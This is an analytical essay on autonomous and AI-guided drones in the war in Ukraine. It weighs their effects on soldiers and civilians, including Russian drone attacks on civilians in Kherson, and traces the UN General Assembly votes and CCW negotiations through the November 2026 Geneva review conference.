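The use of autonomy to intercept drones is a poor argument for autonomous drones that hunt soldiers. An incoming Shahed has nobody on board and flies in a way that few civilian objects do, whereas a man walking along a track may be a soldier or a farmer. A government could accept the case for automatic air defence and still support the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

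### A side's own soldiers

There is good evidence that machines protect the soldiers who use them, but most of it comes from machines that people control. Farrell (2026) reports in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that Ukrainian ground robots completed over 30,000 missions, including deliveries and evacuations, in October 2026, four times as many as in January. On routes that enemy drones watch constantly, sending a robot instead of a driver clearly reduces the danger.

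In April 2026 Zelensky said that robots had carried out over 22,000 missions in three months, and that lives had therefore been "saved more than 22,000 times". The Moscow Times (2026), which reported the remark, describes the robots as remote-controlled or semi-autonomous. Zelensky's figure counts missions, and many soldiers would have survived the same missions. The number of lives saved must therefore be much lower, though nobody has published a better estimate.

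In late 2025, armed robots held a front-line position for 45 days. Operators controlled them from safe locations, and soldiers reloaded them every 48 hours. "Robots do not bleed," a commander in Ukraine's Third Army Corps told The Cipher Brief. The operation supports Strawser's principle that commanders should not expose soldiers to unnecessary danger, but a person still decided when to shoot.

According to Kramer, some Ukrainian commanders think a rapid move to unmanned fighting is unrealistic in muddy trenches. Ordinary soldiers seem keener, and half a dozen told Kramer they backed Fedorov's efforts to reduce the number of people at the front. Autonomy could protect more soldiers when jamming makes remote control impossible and the alternative is to send infantry, but it is unknown how often that happens.

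### Enemy soldiers

Drones cause roughly 70 to 80% of battlefield casualties in the war, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025). NV's *Robotics will inevitably reshape warfare, Fedorov says* reports a higher figure from Fedorov, who claims that Ukrainian drones now account for about 95% of Russian losses along the front. Two months later, according to Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026), he gave 95% as drones' share of battlefield strikes. These are different measures, since a strike on an empty truck causes no casualties, and his use of the same number for both suggests that he was speaking loosely.

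Pilots flew most of these drones, although people sometimes cite such figures to show that autonomous weapons have taken over the war. Only a tiny share of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance in 2024, and even those usually attacked targets that a person had confirmed. The estimates show how deadly cheap drones are, but they are almost no help in judging what happens when software chooses the target.

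Advocates mean to save the lives of Ukrainian soldiers. As minister, Fedorov planned to do this by raising Russian losses from about 35,000 killed and wounded a month to more than 50,000. He told Kramer that losses at that level would slow the invasion and then halt it. This might reduce deaths overall if it shortened the war, but that depends on how Russia would respond. Fedorov also expects that machines will eventually do all the fighting, with no people at the front.

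The law of armed conflict allows armies to kill enemy fighters, but not those who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who recalled seeing no Ukrainian soldiers on the battlefield, "only drones", until he surrendered. A soldier can give himself up to a drone if somebody is watching the video and understands the gesture.

Kokhanovskyy said the drones in his test sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of each drone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Operators later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the attack had destroyed a truck and killed "a couple of soldiers". Even if his account is accurate, nobody could have seen whether either soldier had tried to surrender.

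Better software might recognise surrender. Ukraine has more than five million annotated battlefield videos and has begun to offer them to companies from allied countries for training AI. Some of the videos show people running or hiding as drones approach. Engineers could use this footage to teach a drone to recognise when it should not attack, or to chase people who run.

### Civilians and the pilots in Kherson

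Short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380 in October 2026, or 19% of the month's civilian casualties, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine. In May they killed 64 and injured 539, and were the main cause of civilian casualties near the front, according to the United Nations in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) reports a verified total of at least 395 killed and 2,635 injured from February 2022 to April 2025. That averages about ten deaths a month, so the May and October figures are each more than six times as high.

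These numbers are minimums, and they are least reliable for areas under Russian control, which UN monitors cannot enter. They also do not separate piloted drones from self-guided ones. Casualties in the Kherson region dropped in October, which the monitors think may be partly due to a temporary local ceasefire, so the fall in injuries between May and October does not show that drones became better at avoiding civilians.

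In Kherson, a southern city across the Dnipro river from Russian positions, investigators have learned more than anywhere else about who was flying the drones and what they could see. Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old mother of two, was cycling there in September 2024 when a drone followed her for nearly 300 metres and dropped a munition beside her. She survived with wounds to her neck, leg and rib. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) documents at least 45 Russian strikes that appeared to deliberately target civilians or civilian property in two districts. The population of one district, Antonivka, fell by half in seven months.

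*They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, reaches the same conclusion on a larger scale. Investigators interviewed 91 people and established where 124 videos were filmed, many of them drone-camera footage posted by Russian Telegram channels. Most attacks took place in daylight, and the footage showed that the pilots could see their victims clearly. The report says the attacks had killed almost 150 civilians by the time it was published, and concludes that Russian forces committed murder as a crime against humanity. The Commission also examined Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians, but could not corroborate them because Russia did not cooperate.

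A later Commission report described similar attacks in the Dnipropetrovsk and Mykolaiv regions, according to the Washington Examiner's *UN report accuses Russia of crimes against humanity in Kherson drone strikes*.

Defenders of autonomy can point out that these attacks had all the human control campaigners ask for. A person watched each victim, chose the target and could have called off the attack. Arkin hoped for a machine that would refuse such an attack, and a drone whose software refused to strike cyclists would have spared Pavlenko.

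But the Russian army would have had to choose to use that software. One Telegram post about the area read "any movement is a target", a rule that is far easier to program than one that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. A pilot may at least disobey such an order. Kherson shows that human control cannot protect people from a pilot who intends to kill them, but it gives no reason to think that a commander with the same intent would choose a weapon programmed to spare them.

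Critics of autonomy add that a pilot can be prosecuted. The videos matter as much to a prosecution as the pilot does, because they show what the pilot saw and did next. A drone with no video link would leave investigators much less evidence, although they could still pursue the commander who launched it. Human Rights Watch wants armies to keep flight logs and give investigators access to them, which would help with or without a video link. The group knew of no credible Russian effort to investigate the Kherson attacks, so the chance of a trial did little to protect people at the time.

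### Mistakes, and an invented example

Civilians are in danger from error as well as from deliberate murder. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, said that recognition software had misidentified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the mistake helped to convince the military that a person must confirm each target. In her interview with Nover, *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar described this requirement as more a safety measure than an ethical one. She said Ukraine's priority was something efficient "that can kill Russians".

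This suggests that even a desperate army does not want its drones to kill its own troops. Armies have less reason to notice errors that harm other people. Illia, a Ukrainian soldier who admires automated guidance, told AI Frontiers that it locks on to a vehicle whether or not the vehicle is civilian. Russian soldiers sometimes travel in civilian vehicles or wear civilian clothes, which makes it harder for both software and pilots to tell them from civilians. Danilo, another soldier, thought a human must take part in every process.

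Guidance can also go wrong after someone has picked a proper target. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet lock on to an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

Software that makes more mistakes per launch than a pilot could still do less harm if it needed fewer launches. A hypothetical example shows how, using hit rates from the middle of the ranges that CSIS reports and made-up error rates.

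Suppose an army wants 30 hits. Pilots who succeed 15% of the time need 200 launches, while self-guided drones that succeed 75% of the time need 40. If 1% of the piloted launches strike the wrong object, such as a civilian car, that makes two wrong strikes. The self-guided drones will make fewer only if their error rate is below 5%.

| Invented case | Launches | Hits | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
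| Piloted, 1% error rate | 200 | 30 | 2 |
| Self-guided, 4% error rate, same number of hits | 40 | 30 | 1.6 on average |
| Self-guided, 4% error rate, same number of launches | 200 | 150 | 8 |

The software in the second row makes four times as many errors per launch as the pilots, but it strikes fewer wrong objects for the same number of hits because it needs fewer launches. However, an army that owns 200 drones may well launch all 200. It then gets five times as many hits as it did with pilots and four times as many wrong strikes. Wrong strikes per hit fall slightly, but more civilians are harmed. Launching every drone is the more realistic case for Ukraine because Fedorov aims to raise Russian casualties.

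The 5% threshold also depends on comparing the software with average pilots. Skilled pilots who hit 40% of the time would need 75 launches to get 30 hits. At the same 1% error rate, they would make 0.75 wrong strikes on average, so the software would need an error rate below 2% to do better.

Software that picked its own targets, instead of attacking ones a pilot had confirmed, might also hit less than 75% of the time and make more mistakes. Bondar told Nover that the number of false positives was still "way too high" to trust the technology, but gave no figure.

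## What states and ban campaigners did at the United Nations

After the invasion, states argued about autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly in New York and under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva. The General Assembly votes by majority, but its resolutions on such matters are not binding. The CCW can produce a treaty, but only by consensus. Supporters of new rules won every General Assembly vote but failed to get a negotiating mandate in the CCW.

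### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). It passed the second on 2 December 2024, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the second resolution. Ukraine abstained, as did Poland, Romania, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, according to the roll call in the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

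The third resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States and Israel joined the opponents, and Poland abstained again. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists only the countries that opposed or abstained. Ukraine, Romania and the Baltic states are not among them, so each either voted in favour or did not vote. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries backed the next resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

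These totals overstate support for a treaty. The 2024 resolution only arranged informal consultations in New York. Human Rights Watch reports that the resolution went no further because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed a mandate to negotiate. The United States then voted for the resolution.

The roll call does not record why Ukraine abstained in 2024. Fear of Russia cannot fully explain the abstentions, since Finland and Norway both border Russia and voted in favour. Ukraine gave its general view of military AI in a 2025 submission to the UN, stating that it used such technology "exclusively" to defend itself, as the UN Charter allows. It also warned that an arms race could produce fully autonomous weapons, and that rushing AI with poor target recognition into weapons could kill more civilians.

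The submission noted that no multilateral framework controlled the spread of these weapons, but it did not ask for a treaty. That September, President Zelensky told the General Assembly that the world needed rules for AI in weapons as urgently as it needed to stop the spread of nuclear arms. Less than a year later, Fedorov disclosed that Ukraine had tested a drone that chose its own targets. Ukraine could want rules for everyone and still build such weapons while there are none, but it has not said which rules it would accept.

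The American reversal seems to reflect a general change of policy rather than a response to events in Ukraine. The United States had changed presidents between the two votes, and on the same day as the 2025 vote it also opposed a broader resolution on military AI.

### Russia's case against new law

Russia voted against the resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2025. In November 2024, in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), it objected that talks in New York would undermine those in Geneva, where the states that develop these weapons take part. It also argued that existing humanitarian law fully covers autonomous weapons and needs no adapting, and that such weapons can be more effective than human operators and make errors less likely. In September 2026 a Russian delegate said that human control was important, but that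 each state should decide what form it takes.

Russia's claim about errors is close to Arkin's, but Arkin also supported a moratorium. Russia gave no test results in its statement and opposed prohibitions on developing or using the weapons.

Russia also argued that obeying existing law in good faith would address every concern. Its drone attacks on civilians in Kherson, which existing law plainly forbids, make it less credible when it argues for relying on good faith. However, the attacks do not show that a new treaty would have helped, because an army that ignores the ban on attacking civilians could also ignore a rule about software. New rules would be most useful to armies that intend to comply but do not know, for example, how long they may let a drone search for targets.

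### Two drones under the draft text

From 2024 the Group of Governmental Experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft of what an agreement might contain. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised it as the talks went on. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks.

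The text does not cover a drone with terminal guidance that has locked on to a truck its pilot marked, because a person identified and selected the truck. The drone remains outside the text even if jamming then cuts its link to the pilot.

The draft text covers a drone that a crew sends to search a stretch of road and attack any armoured vehicle it recognises. The crew chooses the place and the type of target, but the draft specifies that setting such parameters does not exclude a weapon from the category.

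A drone that can attack with or without a pilot, as soldiers described the Bumblebee, is harder to classify. If "can" in the text refers to what the machine is capable of, the text covers the Bumblebee even on a piloted flight. If it refers to how the crew uses the machine, the text covers the Bumblebee only on missions where it attacks without a pilot.

The draft would prohibit using any weapon it covers whose effects could not be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. For the others, it recommended limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Under the draft, states "should" also restrict these weapons to "military objects". That seems to exclude hunting soldiers, but it is a recommendation rather than a prohibition.

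The drones in Kokhanovskyy's account of Chasiv Yar, which were meant to destroy everything in an area, would fit the description of an autonomous weapon. Whether their use was prohibited would depend on what the crew knew about who was in the area. The lack of a radio link would not by itself make their use prohibited, because the draft accepts a self-destruct mechanism in place of a remote off switch.

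### More support for a weaker text

When the Group met on 2 March 2026, over 40 states supported negotiating on the basis of the rolling text. By the end of the week, a group of African states and others had joined them, bringing the number to over 70, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Women's International League for Peace and Freedom).

The American delegation that week rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Varella connects this with the US government's dispute with Anthropic, which does not allow its AI model Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The government had pressed the company to change its terms and designated it a "supply chain risk" when it refused. The dispute may have hardened the American position but cannot have created it, because the United States had helped keep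 "human control" out of the Group's texts before 2022.

On 4 September the Group adopted a final report by consensus. It included a description of autonomous weapons, confirmed that humanitarian law applies to them, and recognised that complying with the law requires control and human judgement. Delegates discussed the result the following week, in a meeting transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Several regretted what the Group had cut:

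- the requirements that weapons be reliable and predictable, and that their actions be traceable afterwards
- legal reviews of weapons after modification
- the explicit prohibition on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited

Austria complained that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The ICRC regretted that the report mostly restated general principles without turning them into specific guidance for the people who build and use these weapons. The United States praised the report and wanted more time to work out how existing law applies, a question the CCW had been discussing since 2014. Russia could also welcome the report because it imposed no new obligations.

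### "Already in use"

The war made it harder for campaigners to present a treaty as a ban agreed before the weapons were used, like the one on blinding lasers, but it let them argue that rules were overdue. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, quotes Brazil's delegate telling the November conference that autonomous weapons "are already in use" and that "we are late" in writing rules for them. A briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026) linked to a New York Times Magazine article on Ukraine's AI drones and a Bloomberg article on the American military's use of AI.

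Campaigners often failed to distinguish between different technologies. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said after the conference that autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", was being deployed on the battlefield. But software that suggests targets for an officer to approve is not an autonomous weapon under the rolling text, and neither were most of the drones that have killed people in Ukraine. Still, the issue is urgent even if armies are only close to using autonomous weapons, and Fedorov's disclosure is good evidence that Ukraine is close.

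If the weapons are already in use, the closer precedents are the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which states wrote without the largest military powers. But Singapore's delegate said in September that a binding treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons had not joined it. India wanted the Group to keep deliberating, and asked states not to stigmatise new technology and to recognise that they face different threats.

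Events near Ukraine give this objection some support. In 2025 the three Baltic states, Poland and Finland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which shows that a ban can lose members when they feel threatened. That is a reason to write rules that states would still accept under threat, and several supporters of negotiations proposed something similar. Norway wanted binding rules to be an aim of the talks but was willing to combine prohibitions with regulations and practical guidelines. Switzerland was open to a mixture of legal and political commitments.

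Other wars also influenced the debate. Israel and the United States had used AI-enabled targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting. Varella cited the harm in both places as a reason for a treaty and did not mention Ukraine.

The jump in support in March 2026 came four years into the war in Ukraine and at about the time of the American war on Iran. African governments acting as a bloc may have contributed as much to it as either war did. In September Algeria, again speaking for the African parties, called for negotiations. The war in Ukraine made the weapons easier to picture, but there is little evidence that it changed many governments' votes.

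### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's review conference had to decide what would follow the Group's report. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year's talks (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. The United States proposed five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the cluster munitions treaty, dismissed the US timetable and said states could negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

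Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported that diplomats had expected Russia to object to the European Union and other observers taking the floor. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A clear majority had backed Schialer's plan, and a dozen states supported the faster plan.

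The text then grew weaker in closed meetings, which Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed draft by draft:

| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | To negotiate a protocol, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | To negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
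| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | To "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By two in the morning, the majority had already dropped any promise of a legally binding result. Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. The conference ended shortly before five with the last version of the text.

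Over five years, supporters of a treaty got the wording changed from "possible measures" in the 2021 mandate to "an instrument", though states have not decided what legal force it would have. States are to continue talks in 2027 and complete their work by 2028. ABC News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that it could also be viewed pessimistically.

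Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to the advocacy group Lex International, blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had been filibustering, while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. The two accounts are reasonably compatible, since the United States helped to weaken the text earlier in the week and Russia rejected the final compromise.

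Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now write it outside the CCW. South Africa, which wants negotiations, had warned in September that moving them out of the CCW would deepen divisions. States could adopt a treaty outside the CCW without Russia's consent, but it would not bind Russia.

### Where Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine stood

Reports of the conference differ on these four countries. In Bot Mutiny's summary, European and NATO states "including Ukraine" supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one. The same summary lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement.

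France and Germany had been among 50 states that called on 22 October for a mandate to negotiate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Their own statements in September were more cautious. France told the preparatory meeting that the next mandate "could be" one for negotiations and that it would work with everyone towards a consensus. Germany wanted work on a "meaningful instrument" and did not say whether it should be binding. Both countries therefore wanted the talks to produce something definite, but neither statement committed them to a treaty, so both statements are compatible with preferring a non-binding text in November.

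Of the three, Britain was the furthest from supporting a treaty. It did not join the October appeal. In September it had asked for a new mandate that would build on the Group's report and keep the consensus behind it, but it did not mention negotiations or binding rules.

Ukraine did not speak in that September debate, and Bot Mutiny quotes no Ukrainian delegate from November. Openness to a protocol would fit Zelensky's speech and the warnings in Ukraine's submission. But being willing to consider a protocol is a much weaker position than proposing one, as seven states did, and it does not show whether Ukraine would accept limits on the drones it is developing.
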